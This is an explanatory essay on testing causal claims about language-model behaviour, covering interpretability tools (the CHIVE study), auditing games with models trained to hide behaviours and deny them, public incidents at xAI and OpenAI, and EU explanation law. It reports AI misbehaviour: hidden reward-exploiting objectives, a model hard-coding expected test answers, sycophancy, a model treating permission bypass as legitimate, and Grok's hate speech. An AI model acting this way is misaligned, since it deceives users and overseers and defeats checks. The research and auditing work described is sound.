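The error depends mostly on both names appearing together, since renaming either one removes most of it. The result for "upper" and "lower" suggests that the names' meanings matter as well as their exact wording. The rest of the script seems to make no difference.

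The agent's written explanation is less reliable than its measurements. The agent lists the request to find bugs under refuted hypotheses, because it was testing whether Gemma had noticed a bug and kept quiet to be helpful. But the request halved the error rate, a drop of about four standard errors, so it clearly affected the output. The agent also claims that the names create an expectation that overrides Gemma's own arithmetic. The edits are compatible with this claim about Gemma's internal process but do not test it. The researchers expect many of these explanations to be partly wrong, and they based their test questions only on the measured effects of edits.

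### True and false claims

Each test question is a claim that a particular edit would change the behaviour rate by at least 30 percentage points in either direction. The researchers labelled a claim true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15. They discarded results in between.

The gap between the two limits makes sampling error less likely to produce a wrong label. With 30 responses to each prompt, a change of 50 points is very unlikely to occur by chance.

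The false claims are not easy to spot, because each describes an edit that the investigating agent thought worth trying. The researchers also removed claims with vague explanations, claims that a second agent could not reproduce, and claims whose edit changed several things at once. For Gemma, applying these filters and balancing the numbers of true and false claims reduced the set from 4,433 claims to 1,294.

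### Three tools that read activations

The predictor, Claude Opus 4.8, read a conversation and a claim about it, then estimated the probability that the claim was true. In three other versions of the test, it could also use one tool up to five times.

The first tool is an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) put placeholder tokens in the oracle's prompt, add the other model's activations at those positions, and ask a question in ordinary English. They trained the oracle on about a million examples of three kinds: questions about a system prompt, yes/no questions about a text, and requests to predict the words just before or after the place the activations came from.

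The second is a natural-language autoencoder, which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. It consists of two language models. One writes an English description of an activation, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards descriptions that allow an accurate reconstruction. The researchers measure accuracy as

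1 − (average squared error of the reconstruction) / (average squared distance of activations from their mean)

A score of 0 is no better than always guessing the average activation, and 1 is perfect. Their autoencoders scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

A description can score high and still be false. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) objects that the score compares vectors rather than claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that descriptions usually get the general theme right but can include false details, such as a king the text never mentions.

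Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested how well one autoencoder's descriptions separate true statements from false ones. The judge was the autoencoder's own reconstructing model, which ranked the description of the right activation above descriptions of other activations in all 320 comparisons. When the alternative was the same description with one claim falsified, the model ranked the true version higher in only 60.2 percent of 35 comparisons. The standard error was 6.7 points, so the second result is not clearly better than guessing.

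The third tool is a sparse autoencoder, which breaks an activation into a small number of features from a large learned list. It rebuilds activations, whereas the related transcoder used to trace circuits approximates the layers that compute them. For each position in the conversation, the predictor received the 15 most active features, each with a short label.

### No gain over reading the conversation

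The main measure was AUROC, the probability that the predictor rates a randomly chosen true claim as more likely than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The researchers repeated the test on Gemma with predictors from two other companies.

| Predictor | Conversation only | With activation oracle | With natural-language autoencoder | With sparse autoencoder |
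|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

None of the tools improved any predictor's score, and two of them made Gemini's considerably worse. Replacing Gemma with a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, did not help, nor did having Qwen3-8B write out its reasoning first. Allowing more or fewer consultations made no clear difference. The researchers also had another model, Claude Fable 5, spend a night trying to improve each tool's instructions and settings, without success.

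The tools did affect the predictor's judgments. When Opus read only the conversation, it judged 73 percent of true claims and 74 percent of false claims correctly. When it also had the natural-language autoencoder's descriptions, it judged 63 percent of true claims and 81 percent of false claims correctly, and its overall accuracy fell by about two points. The descriptions made it more likely to predict that an edit would have no effect.

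The tools' outputs usually described both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never connected them. A judge model searched the autoencoder's descriptions for a statement that the edited feature caused the behaviour. It found such a statement for 3 of 479 true claims (0.6 percent). Searching the descriptions of every token, including those the predictor had not looked at, raised this only to 1.2 percent.

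Weaker clues were more common. The judge found something that supported the proposed connection for 47 percent of true claims and 30 percent of false ones. Adding these clues to the predictor's original estimates improved AUROC by only 0.001, so they seem to contain mostly information that was already in the conversation.

In one case, a user asked what kinds of goals streamers set on the video site Twitch, and Gemma looked up the goals of a streamer called "xqc". The user had not mentioned him. His name was in the prompt only as the default setting of an unrelated tool, and changing that setting stopped the behaviour. The autoencoder's descriptions at "xqc" were about famous streamers, which was plausible because he is one, but they led Opus to conclude wrongly that Gemma had thought of a well-known name by itself. Opus's estimate that changing the setting would matter fell from 0.56 to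 0.32.

In another case, the autoencoder helped Opus make a better prediction. Gemma recommended MiniLM, a model that can't generate text, to someone who wanted to build a chatbot. Opus estimated the probability that Gemma would change its advice if the prompt said the chatbot had to reply in natural language. The autoencoder's descriptions contained no sign that Gemma distinguished models that generate text from models that don't, so Opus lowered its estimate from 0.50 to 0.25. The lower estimate was better because adding the requirement had little effect on Gemma's advice.

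### Training models to predict the edits

The researchers also used CHIVE's results to train models to predict their own behaviour. In each example, the model saw one of its own responses, then read a claim about an edit and answered yes or no. The training set had 36,824 examples for Qwen3-8B and 40,368 for the much larger Qwen3.5-397B.

The training carried over to experiments with planted hints, although none of the training examples came from them. In one test, users gave their own opinion of who was at fault in a personal dispute, and the model then had to say whether removing that opinion would change its answer. Before training, Qwen3-8B said yes every time. Afterwards, it said yes 82 percent of the time when the opinion had changed its answer and 9 percent of the time when it had not. Opus 4.8, which read the same conversations without training on Qwen, said yes 67 and 12 percent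 of the time, respectively.

The larger model improved much less on this test, from never answering yes to answering yes in 11 percent of the cases in which the opinion had mattered. On claims from new CHIVE investigations, both trained models had an AUROC within 0.03 of Opus's.

Training a model to write explanations is potentially more useful, because an explanation might reveal a cause the reader had not thought of. With this training, the large model's accuracy in attributing its answers to the hint rose from 59 to 68 percent on the hint tests, while the small model's did not improve. On CHIVE's claims, the trained models' explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because the explanations often gave specific predictions that were wrong.

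The models might have improved by learning how a Qwen model usually behaves, which an outsider could learn from the same examples. These improvements therefore do not show that the models examined their own processing. Researchers use the term privileged access for information about a model's internal state that the model can use but an outside observer cannot.

CHIVE tested for privileged access by training Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B on the same 23,944 examples to predict Qwen's behaviour, then training both to predict Llama's. A model with privileged access should have predicted itself better than the other model did, but neither predicted itself better.

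An earlier experiment with the same two models had found privileged access on hint tests. The researchers suggest that the effect may be fragile, or may require more data to appear when the behaviours are as varied as CHIVE's. Their result is evidence that, with this amount of training, any advantage is too small to matter. It also fits Mayne and colleagues' finding that explanations from another model helped predictors nearly as much as the model's own.

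### Prompt edits as the answer key

CHIVE does not support the conclusion that evidence from prompts is enough without looking inside a model, partly because it did not compare prompt edits with internal evidence. It used prompt edits to determine the correct answers, and compared a predictor that read only the conversation with one that also had help from a tool. Neither predictor could run an edit.

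Every question in the test therefore has an answer that someone can find by changing the prompt. A surprising output caused by a quirk of the weights that no prompt edit affected could not produce a true claim. The screening excluded rare behaviours, and the filters then removed behaviours without a concrete cause. The tools gave no benefit on the unfiltered set of 4,433 claims either, so the filters do not explain the negative result. But the unfiltered claims are also about prompt edits, so they cannot show how well the tools would work on other kinds of question.

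Denamganaï argues that when the conversation settles a question, a tool for reading internals cannot outperform someone who reads the conversation. This may explain part of the result, but Opus misjudged about a quarter of the claims, so there seemed to be room for improvement. It is unknown how much, because some effects may be impossible to predict without running the edit.

The researchers also allowed the tools only to read activations, not change them, reasoning that an agent that could alter the model's internals would come close to running the experiment whose result it was supposed to predict. This restriction rules out activation patching, which provides some of the best evidence about mechanisms. All three tools describe what is present at a given point, while a causal claim says what would happen if something were different. The researchers think activations alone may not contain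 enough information for causal claims, and that tools may need to use the model's weights or circuits.

Im, Oldfield and colleagues (2026) show in *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* that changing a prompt can reveal an influence that a model's responses often don't mention. They asked two models whether the writer of a personal story was in the wrong, with and without the user's suggestion that the writer was. The suggestion lowered a DeepSeek model's agreement with the community's verdict from 72.3 to 62.5 percent, but they found an explicit mention of it in only 113 of 500 responses. A Gemma model's agreement fell from 76.2 to 72.6 percent, and they found explicit mentions in 4 of 500 responses.

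To find where the suggestion affected the model, they kept each response fixed and compared the probabilities of its tokens with and without the suggestion. They then trained a small network to change the model's activations so that one set of probabilities resembled the other. The most important changes were often at the question and at line breaks, spaces and punctuation, rather than at words that expressed the argument.

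They then checked this in the original models by patching activations at those positions. This removed 16.2 percent of the difference in probabilities for Gemma and 19.3 percent for DeepSeek, several times as much as patching the same number of random positions. The researchers call this a substantial part of the suggestion's influence, although more than 80 percent remained unaccounted for. Comparing prompts had already shown that the suggestion affected the answers. Patching also showed where some of that influence passes through the model, which nobody could have learned from the prompt or the response.

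### Why a sine wave?

CHIVE can also find causes outside the prompt. When a user asked a model to convert some code to MATLAB, a programming language for engineers, the model replaced the user's data with a sine wave. Deleting parts of the user's code one by one might never have revealed why. CHIVE's agent tried other MATLAB prompts and other languages, and found that the model also produced sine waves in response to other MATLAB prompts, but never when asked for R or JavaScript.

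The agent concluded that the model strongly defaults to plotting sine waves in MATLAB. In Dretske's terms, the request for MATLAB is the triggering cause of the sine wave, and whatever gave the model this habit is the structuring cause. The edits show only that the habit exists and which language triggers it. The habit may well come from examples in MATLAB manuals and tutorials, but confirming this would require searching the training data.

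In a second case, a learned default overrode an instruction. A user asked Qwen3-8B for an alternate history in which Woodrow Wilson was the world's first fascist dictator. The model described a peace-seeking Wilson in 29 of 30 responses. When the agent gave the character a fictional name, this fell to 3 of 30. In 27 of the original 30 responses, the model's written reasoning included nothing about how it would portray Wilson. One can correctly explain the portrayal by citing the name in the prompt, but the name had this effect only because of what the model had learned about the real president.

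Comparing many prompts can therefore give evidence of a learned default, as in the research on shift ciphers, but only if something in the prompt switches the default on and off.

### Hidden behaviours in auditing games

The CHIVE researchers chose their three tools because such tools had helped in auditing games. In an auditing game, researchers train a model to have a hidden behaviour, and investigators who don't know what it is try to find it. In a game that Marks and colleagues ran in 2025, three of four teams found the model's hidden objective, which was to exploit flaws in how its training scored its responses.

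Fraser-Taliente and colleagues later had AI agents investigate the same model. Agents with a natural-language autoencoder found the root cause of its behaviour more often than agents with other tools, and could do so without seeing its training data. Karvonen and colleagues tested their activation oracles on 20 models, each trained to give clues to a secret word without saying it. The oracles identified the word 21 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for the best earlier tool for reading a model's internals.

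In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger game. They gave each of 56 models one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and trained the models not to confess. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses at the behaviour at the end of each run. A run succeeded if any guess was right.

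The agent succeeded in 35.5 percent of runs with ordinary chat alone. The most effective tools did not read the audited model's internals. The agent succeeded in 58.0 percent of runs with the best tool, which had another model write many varied texts for the audited model to continue without the usual chat format.

The value of internal tools depended on how the researchers had trained the models. The models that were easiest to audit had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had received the weaker of two kinds of training against confessing. On these models, the average success rate rose from 40.2 percent with chat alone to 46.9 percent with an internal tool. On models that had learned from example conversations and received the same weaker training, the rate hardly changed. On models that had received the stronger training, internal tools lowered the rate by 3 to 4 points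 on average.

Some individual gains were large. One model was sceptical about regulating AI, but only when discussing specific laws. The agent found this in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, 8 with a sparse autoencoder and 14 with an activation oracle. The autoencoder had shown active features related to AI governance. The agent also found the behaviour in 15 runs with each of two tools that only sampled text, so finding it did not require access to internals.

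*Would this change your answer?* offers an explanation for why such tools helped in auditing games but not with CHIVE's questions. Training a model on one narrow behaviour can leave traces unrelated to the current prompt. If a model's activations represent gold when nobody has mentioned gold, the investigator has a good guess at the secret word. The cause of a naturally occurring behaviour is usually already in the prompt. In the kettle case, a tool might show that the model represented a clearance sale and a refusal. The staff could already see both in the conversation, and would still not know whether one caused the other.

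This explanation fits both sets of results, but nobody has tested it directly. The results could also differ because the tasks differ. In an auditing game, the investigator must discover what training put into the model, while a CHIVE predictor must judge whether a given edit would change one response. Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by training a model to respond oddly to an ordinary feature of the prompt, then testing whether the tools help identify that feature.

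Sheshadri and colleagues warn that models trained on one narrow behaviour may be easier to audit than models whose problems develop in a less concentrated way. They also found that agents often failed to use useful evidence. One model, for example, cheated on programming problems by writing the expected test answers into its code. The sparse autoencoder showed features related to programming problems, but agents asked general questions about coding instead of checking for cheating.

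### Could someone have guessed the cause?

The strongest argument for tools that read a model's internals may be that they suggest explanations nobody has thought of. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used natural-language autoencoders while auditing Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. Early versions of the model sometimes replied in Russian or another language to a prompt entirely in English.

In the Russian case, the descriptions suggested that the model had fixated on the idea that the user's first language was Russian. They mentioned Russian before the word "vodka" appeared in the prompt. When the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne", the model still answered in Russian, so "vodka" was not needed. In five conversations, each with a different language, the descriptions mentioned the language well before the model began to write in it.

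This led them to look at the training data, where they found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the response in its original language. A model trained on such examples could learn to guess a user's first language from small cues and reply in it. The finding is more useful to a developer than a list of the cues in one prompt, because correcting the data could prevent the problem in other conversations too.

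The autoencoder also provided evidence that Opus 4.6 plans rhymes. Given a first line ending in "grab it", the model usually ended the second line of the couplet with "rabbit". The autoencoder's description of the activations at the end of the first line already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers edited that description to refer to a mouse, turned both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's activations at that point. When the added difference was large enough, the model stopped using "rabbit" and most often chose "mouse" or "house", although the intervention succeeded only about half the time. This is better evidence than the description alone, because the researchers changed the suspected cause and the output changed too.

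The CHIVE researchers tested whether the tool was needed to think of these explanations. They described four of the behaviours, but not their causes, to Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.5, whose training had ended before the autoencoder paper appeared. Each model listed five possible causes, ten times per behaviour. A judge checked whether the cause given in the paper was among the first three.

| Behaviour | Cause reported in the paper | In Opus 4.1's first three guesses | In Opus 4.5's first three guesses |
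|---|---|---|---|
| Replying in a foreign language | Badly translated training data | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Ignoring a calculator's wrong result | The model had worked out the answer itself | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Completing a rhyme | It had chosen the rhyme in advance | 8 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Repeating a wrong answer despite correct reasoning | It had memorised a wrong answer in training | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

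These results weaken the claim that the tool was needed to generate the explanations. They are not conclusive, because the people who wrote the descriptions already knew the causes and may have unintentionally made the causes easier to guess. A guess on a list is also only one of several to check. The autoencoder's descriptions gave the developers a reason to check the training data first, which could save time even if they would eventually have thought to look there.

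In CHIVE's test, the tools did not help with deciding between plausible causes. The developers confirmed the cause by inspecting the data in the language case and by intervening on the model in the rhyming case.

The same issue affects AI companies' safety reports. Anthropic has reported, for example, that a model regarded bypassing its permissions as legitimate. In their summary of the CHIVE study, the researchers point out that this is reassuring only if the model would not have bypassed its permissions without that belief, which is a causal claim. They recommend treating such claims as "suggestive evidence" when they rest only on tools that read activations, and testing them where possible by changing the prompt or the activations. They add that designing an edit that changes only the suspected cause is often difficult.

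## Explanations given after incidents and owed under law

Companies also make causal claims about their models when they explain public failures. In July 2025, Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, praised Adolf Hitler on the social network X and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI blamed three lines in Grok's prompt. It was the organisation best placed to test this explanation, since it had both the prompt and the model.

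### Three lines in Grok's instructions

Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) and the fact-checking site PolitiFact report the following events:

- 4 July: Musk announced that xAI had improved Grok significantly. Over the holiday weekend, xAI changed Grok's public system prompt, telling it to assume that viewpoints from the media are biased and not to shy away from politically incorrect claims.
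- 7 July, about 11 p.m. Pacific time: xAI updated some code "upstream" of the bot. The update unexpectedly brought back a set of deprecated instructions, meaning instructions that xAI had meant to retire.
- 8 July: Grok posted antisemitic replies and praise for Hitler. xAI noticed in the morning and paused Grok's replies that evening. The update had been live for 16 hours.
- 9 July: Musk wrote that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts".
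- 11 July: xAI apologised and published its explanation.

xAI said it had found the cause by running "multiple ablations", which are experiments that remove parts of a system to see what changes. It named three lines:

- "You tell it like it is", followed by a statement that Grok has no fear of upsetting the politically correct.
- "Understand the tone, context and language of the post", followed by an instruction to match them in the reply.
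- "Reply to the post just like a human", followed by requests to be engaging and to avoid repeating what the original post had already said.

According to xAI, these lines led Grok to ignore its "core values" in some cases to engage the user, and to reinforce leanings that users had already shown in a thread, including hate speech. xAI particularly blamed the instruction about tone and context, which it said made Grok prioritize matching earlier posts over responding responsibly.

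The account is useful because it compares Grok before and after a dated change and quotes the suspected text, so anyone can try the lines on another model. xAI had disclosed less two months earlier, when Grok produced false claims about hate crimes against white South Africans in reply to unrelated questions. According to *xAI blames unnamed unauthorized employee*, the company said an employee had bypassed its code review, but it did not disclose what the employee had changed. Grok's output included a more specific explanation, that its system prompt instructed it to accept the claims as real, but this was only the model's explanation of its own behavior.

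However, xAI doesn't say how often the behaviour appeared with or without the lines in its July ablations, how many replies it sampled, or whether it removed the lines one at a time or together. The size of the effect matters because a public chatbot writes so many replies that even a low rate of offensive ones can cause a scandal. If Grok had written 100,000 replies in those 16 hours, a rate of one in a thousand would have produced 100 offensive posts. Three lines that raise the rate from zero to 0.1 percent need a different explanation than if they raised it to 20 percent.

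The statement also leaves the instruction's exact wording unclear. When xAI describes the effects, it quotes an instruction to "follow the tone and context" of the user, but those words do not appear in the line it published. Testing several wordings would help show whether the line's meaning or its phrasing caused the effects.

xAI's changes to the public prompt over the holiday weekend are another possible cause. *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reports that users were already complaining about them on 8 July. The deprecated instructions fit the timing better, because the worst posts appeared within a day of their return, but the two sets of instructions may have worked together. xAI could have checked this by varying both sets, but its description of the ablations mentions only one. *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific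 behavior"* (The Decoder) notes that after the incident, xAI kept a line in the revised prompt that encourages politically incorrect claims if evidence supports them. xAI presumably did not think such a line could cause the posts by itself.

If Grok was mainly echoing other users, its extremist replies should have been concentrated in threads that already contained extremist posts. Engadget reports that some replies contained unprompted Nazi references. If nothing in those threads resembled the replies, neither echoing nor Musk's remark about compliance can explain them. The prompt line about not being afraid to offend people might explain them, but xAI did not publish separate results for each line.

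### "Independent of the underlying language model"

xAI added that the faulty update was "independent of the underlying language model that powers @grok", in a statement quoted in iHeart's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025). This is plausible if it means that the update left the model's weights alone. The instructions can then explain why Grok behaved differently on 8 July than it had a few days before. But the statement could also give readers the impression that the model had no part in the behaviour. Removing lines from a prompt cannot show that, because the model stays the same throughout the experiment.

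None of the three lines mentions Jews or Hitler. A person told to be blunt, match the tone of a conversation and keep it engaging would not normally start praising Hitler, even in unpleasant company. An explanation of why Grok did has to include what it learned in training, which is the structuring cause in Dretske's sense. PolitiFact likewise attributes Grok's repeated problems to its training material as well as its instructions. As The Decoder points out, xAI publishes Grok's system prompts but little about its training data or alignment methods, so outsiders can study the trigger much more easily than the structuring cause.

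Giving the same instructions and threads to a different model would help separate the two. Each percentage in the invented results below is the share of replies that endorse extremist views.

| Model | Without the three lines | With the three lines |
|---|---|---|
| Grok's model | 0.1% | 5% |
| Another company's model | 0.1% | 0.2% |

With these results, the lines would explain why Grok changed overnight, and a difference between the models would explain why the lines affected Grok so much more. If the other model's rate also rose to 5 percent, the lines would be dangerous for more than one model, and xAI would have a better case for blaming the lines alone. Five hundred replies from each model would be enough to distinguish 5 percent from 0.2 percent.

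Tests by the *New York Times* also suggest that an instruction's effect depends on the model and the topic. According to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*, the newspaper repeated the same questions as xAI changed Grok. By 11 July, the answers had moved right on more than half of the questions, especially those about government and the economy, but Grok still leaned left on abortion and discrimination. The newspaper took this as a sign that system prompts give Musk only limited control. The comparison covers several updates, so it cannot isolate the effect of any one line of the prompt.

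### Why Grok 4 looked up Elon Musk's opinions

In the same week, users noticed that xAI's new model, Grok 4, often searched for Musk's opinions before answering controversial questions. When asked for a one-word answer on whom it supported in the Israeli-Palestinian conflict, it searched X for Musk's posts on the subject. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) reports that several users reproduced the behaviour. The model did not do this for harmless questions, such as which type of mango is best.

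Grok 4's system prompt contained no instruction to consult Elon Musk. Its instruction for controversial topics was to find sources that represented all parties. But the wording of the question mattered. When users asked "Who should one" support instead of "Who do you" support, Grok gave a longer answer that drew on a range of sources. The word "you" therefore helped trigger the searches, but that doesn't explain what the word had to do with Musk.

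xAI's explanation, which Willison (2025) quotes on his blog, supplies the missing step. When asked what it thought, the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions. It knew that it was a product of xAI, so it looked up what the company or Musk had said in order to align itself with them. Grok's written reasoning and its searches fit this account. The searches are the stronger evidence, because they are actions that anyone can see in the log. If Grok's prompt names xAI as its developer, deleting the name would test part of the explanation.

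By 13 July, xAI had written in a system prompt comment that it did not want this behaviour and that "a fix to the underlying model is in the works". Two days later, it announced a new instruction in the prompt that responses "must stem from your independent analysis" and not from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. xAI thus treated the model as the source of the behaviour and used the prompt to suppress it.

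Grok 4 also gave strange answers when users asked for its surname. It doesn't have one, so it searched the web and found a viral meme about the time Grok had called itself "MechaHitler". A prompt-based account explains much of this case, because the search result was part of the text the model used to write its answer. xAI told Grok not to trust outside sources about its own identity and to avoid searching for them. xAI later added the words "even when asked", which suggests the original instruction had not covered every case.

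### ChatGPT's flattery in April 2025

An earlier incident at OpenAI shows how easily people can mistake a remedy for a cause. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update that made GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, sycophantic. The company wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

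An OpenAI employee, Aidan McLaughlin, initially blamed "a system message that had unintended behavior effects" and said the company had found a fix. Willison (2025) then compared leaked copies of the old and new system prompts. The old prompt contained an instruction to "match the user's vibe", while the new one contained an instruction to avoid "sycophantic flattery". The old instruction seemed an obvious cause of the behavior. In another post, Willison wrote that he had decided to believe this explanation "in the absence of a denial".

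OpenAI later confirmed that the line was not the cause, and other observers said it had been in the prompt since long before the problem began. A line that was present both before and after a change in behaviour cannot by itself explain the change. The line might still have made the new model's flattery worse, but finding out would require running the new model with and without it.

OpenAI attributed the problem to training. After a model has learned from examples of good responses, OpenAI has it write new ones and scores them using several reward signals, such as whether they are correct, safe and popular with users. Training then makes high-scoring responses more likely. The April update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, so these ratings can reward sycophancy. OpenAI thinks this and other changes weakened the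 main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The AI newsletter Interconnects reports that the update changed both the model's weights and its system prompt.

According to OpenAI's report, the company first edited the system prompt, late on Sunday 27 April, to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday it began returning ChatGPT to the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* describes longer-term plans to refine both its training techniques and its system prompts.

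OpenAI's explanation is only partly established. Returning to the old model reversed every change in the update at once, so OpenAI could not tell from this which change was responsible. It called its view an "early assessment" and wrote that each change may have contributed, although each had looked beneficial on its own. To identify the cause more precisely, OpenAI would have to train versions of the model that leave out the changes individually and in combination.

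The report also mentions ChatGPT's memory feature, which can bring details from a user's earlier conversations into the prompt. OpenAI had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence that it did so in general. In those cases, part of the cause may have been in the prompt. OpenAI does not report how often the behaviour occurred in the old model, the new model or the new model with the edited prompt. Its checks before release did not include a test for sycophancy, although some of its expert testers had felt that the model was "slightly" off.

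### When a remedy reveals the cause

The companies changed the prompt in all of these cases, but only one change consisted of removing the alleged cause.

| Behaviour | Cause, according to the company | Change to the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Grok's antisemitic posts | Deprecated instructions | Removed those instructions |
| Grok 4's searches for Musk's opinions | The model's reasoning that it should align itself with xAI | Added a line requiring independent analysis |
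| ChatGPT's sycophancy | Changes to training | Replaced a line about matching the user with one against flattery |

A prompt edit can stop a behaviour without showing what caused it. In the kettle case, adding the line "Always refund damaged goods" would probably end the refusals whether they came from the clearance line, the model's tuning or something else. Deleting only the clearance line would better test whether that line caused them.

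Even removing the right line may prove little if other things change at the same time. xAI removed the deprecated instructions, but it also "refactored the entire system" and introduced a new system prompt. The antisemitic posts stopped after these changes, but that is weak evidence that the three lines caused them. The ablations would be much better evidence if xAI published the results.

The distinction matters because another company that builds a product on the same model will usually write its own system prompt, which may not include the line that suppresses the behaviour. If the tendency is in the weights, the behaviour could reappear in that product. Still, a company can reduce harm before it understands the cause, and OpenAI was right to edit the prompt on Sunday night instead of waiting to learn which reward signal was at fault.

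### What European law requires

xAI and OpenAI chose what to explain and how much evidence to publish. When an organisation uses automation to make an important decision about a person, European law may give that person a right to an explanation.

One source of this right is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data. Article 15(1)(h) covers decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects. The person affected can ask the organisation responsible for using their data (the controller) for "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about the likely consequences.

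The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) interpreted these words in case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her creditworthiness as too low. When she asked for an explanation, Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given equal weight to certain facts about her and gave her a score that indicated very good credit, which did not fit the refusal.

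An expert appointed by a court in Vienna thought the firm should disclose the formula, the value it had assigned to her for each factor, and a list of other people's scores so that she could check its calculations. The CJEU based its answer on what she would need to challenge the decision. It held that she had a right to a concise and intelligible explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, and that she must be able to understand which of her personal data the firm had used. The CJEU's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), which is not binding, adds that she must be able to understand how the firm had used them.

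According to the CJEU, neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. A firm also cannot avoid its duty by pleading that the process is complicated. For profiling like this, the court suggested that a national court could accept something close to a counterfactual explanation, describing to what extent a change in the woman's data would have led to a different result.

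The words "actually applied" matter just as much because they require something like faithfulness. A plausible list of reasons is not enough if the decision depended on something else. The CJEU held that Dun & Bradstreet had to explain how it reached the actual result, including why that result differed from the one it had given the woman.

If a firm objects that an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the information to the supervisory authority or court, which decides how much the person may see. The CJEU rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret.

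### Article 86 and its date

The other source is Article 86 of the EU AI Act, which covers certain decisions that a deployer, the organisation using a high-risk AI system, makes "on the basis of the output" of that system. It applies to most of the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as employment and education. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects on a person, and that person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can then ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of "the main elements of the decision taken".

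Article 86 does not require the decision to be solely automated, so it can apply when a human makes the final decision. It applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, and other laws may create exceptions. Goethals and colleagues presume that explaining a system's role would include explaining why it gave that person an output with a particular characteristic. Their reading is reasonable, but it comes from researchers who develop such explanations, not a court.

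It is not entirely clear when people can start using this right, which is set out in Article 86 of the AI Act. The Act applies in general from 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed several parts of it. The consolidated text in Holistic AI's *Article 113* lists the exceptions to the general date, and Article 86 is not among them, so on that wording the right already applies.

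However, the Omnibus postponed the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk, which will now apply from 2 December 2027. One could argue that Article 86 already covers these systems because the annex lists them, or that it does not yet cover them because no system is legally high-risk until the classification rules apply. The Act will generally apply to systems already in use on that date only if their design changes significantly afterwards, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. An older system could therefore remain outside the Act for several more years.

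### A refused claim for benefits

Suppose a public benefits office uses a language model to draft its decisions. The prompt contains the eligibility rules, the applicant's form and her bank statements. Under the rules, applicants may have up to €10,000 in savings, not counting compensation for injuries. One applicant has €13,000, but €5,000 of it is injury compensation, which appears on her bank statement as "comp. pmt". She qualifies, but the model drafts a refusal stating that her savings exceed the limit, and a caseworker signs it.

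When she asks for an explanation, the office runs the original prompt and three edited versions 100 times each.

| Version of the prompt | Refusals in 100 runs |
|---|---|
| Original | 92 |
| Savings reduced from €13,000 to €9,000 | 5 |
| "comp. pmt" written out as "injury compensation" | 11 |
| Nationality changed to that of the office's own country | 71 |

The office could tell her that the refusal depended on her savings, that it probably resulted from an unclear label on a €5,000 payment, and that a clear label would probably have led to a different draft. The CJEU suggested that this kind of information might be enough for a credit profile. She could use the information to challenge the decision by proving that the payment was compensation.

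But the office would mislead her if it mentioned only her savings. That explanation would be true, but it would hide possible discrimination, because changing her nationality reduced refusals by 21 percentage points, about four standard errors. The office has to think of testing her nationality and be willing to report the result. Goethals and colleagues suggest that someone looking for bias could limit the search to sensitive attributes and gendered pronouns, which would make such a test easier to run routinely.

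The edits show only part of the "principles actually applied", namely that the label mattered in this file. The office would have to test other files to find out whether the model counts every unidentified payment as savings. The office probably cannot find out why the model learned to do this, because another company trained it. The reason in the refusal letter does not settle the question either, since it is only a self-explanation.

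Chance also played a part, since in 8 of 100 runs the model would not have refused the same applicant with the same data. The CJEU's case concerned a credit score, and the judgment does not discuss systems whose output varies when the input stays the same. The office could at least tell her that chance affects the result, which she would want to know when deciding whether to challenge it.

Article 86 requires an explanation of the model's role in the procedure. That role depends on what the caseworker did, so no experiment on the prompt can explain it. If caseworkers spend twenty seconds on each draft and change 2 in 500, the model is in practice making most of the decisions. If they check every bank statement against the rules, the applicant also needs to know why this caseworker accepted the draft. Records of the caseworkers' changes and an interview with the person who signed the letter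 would be more useful than further runs of the model.

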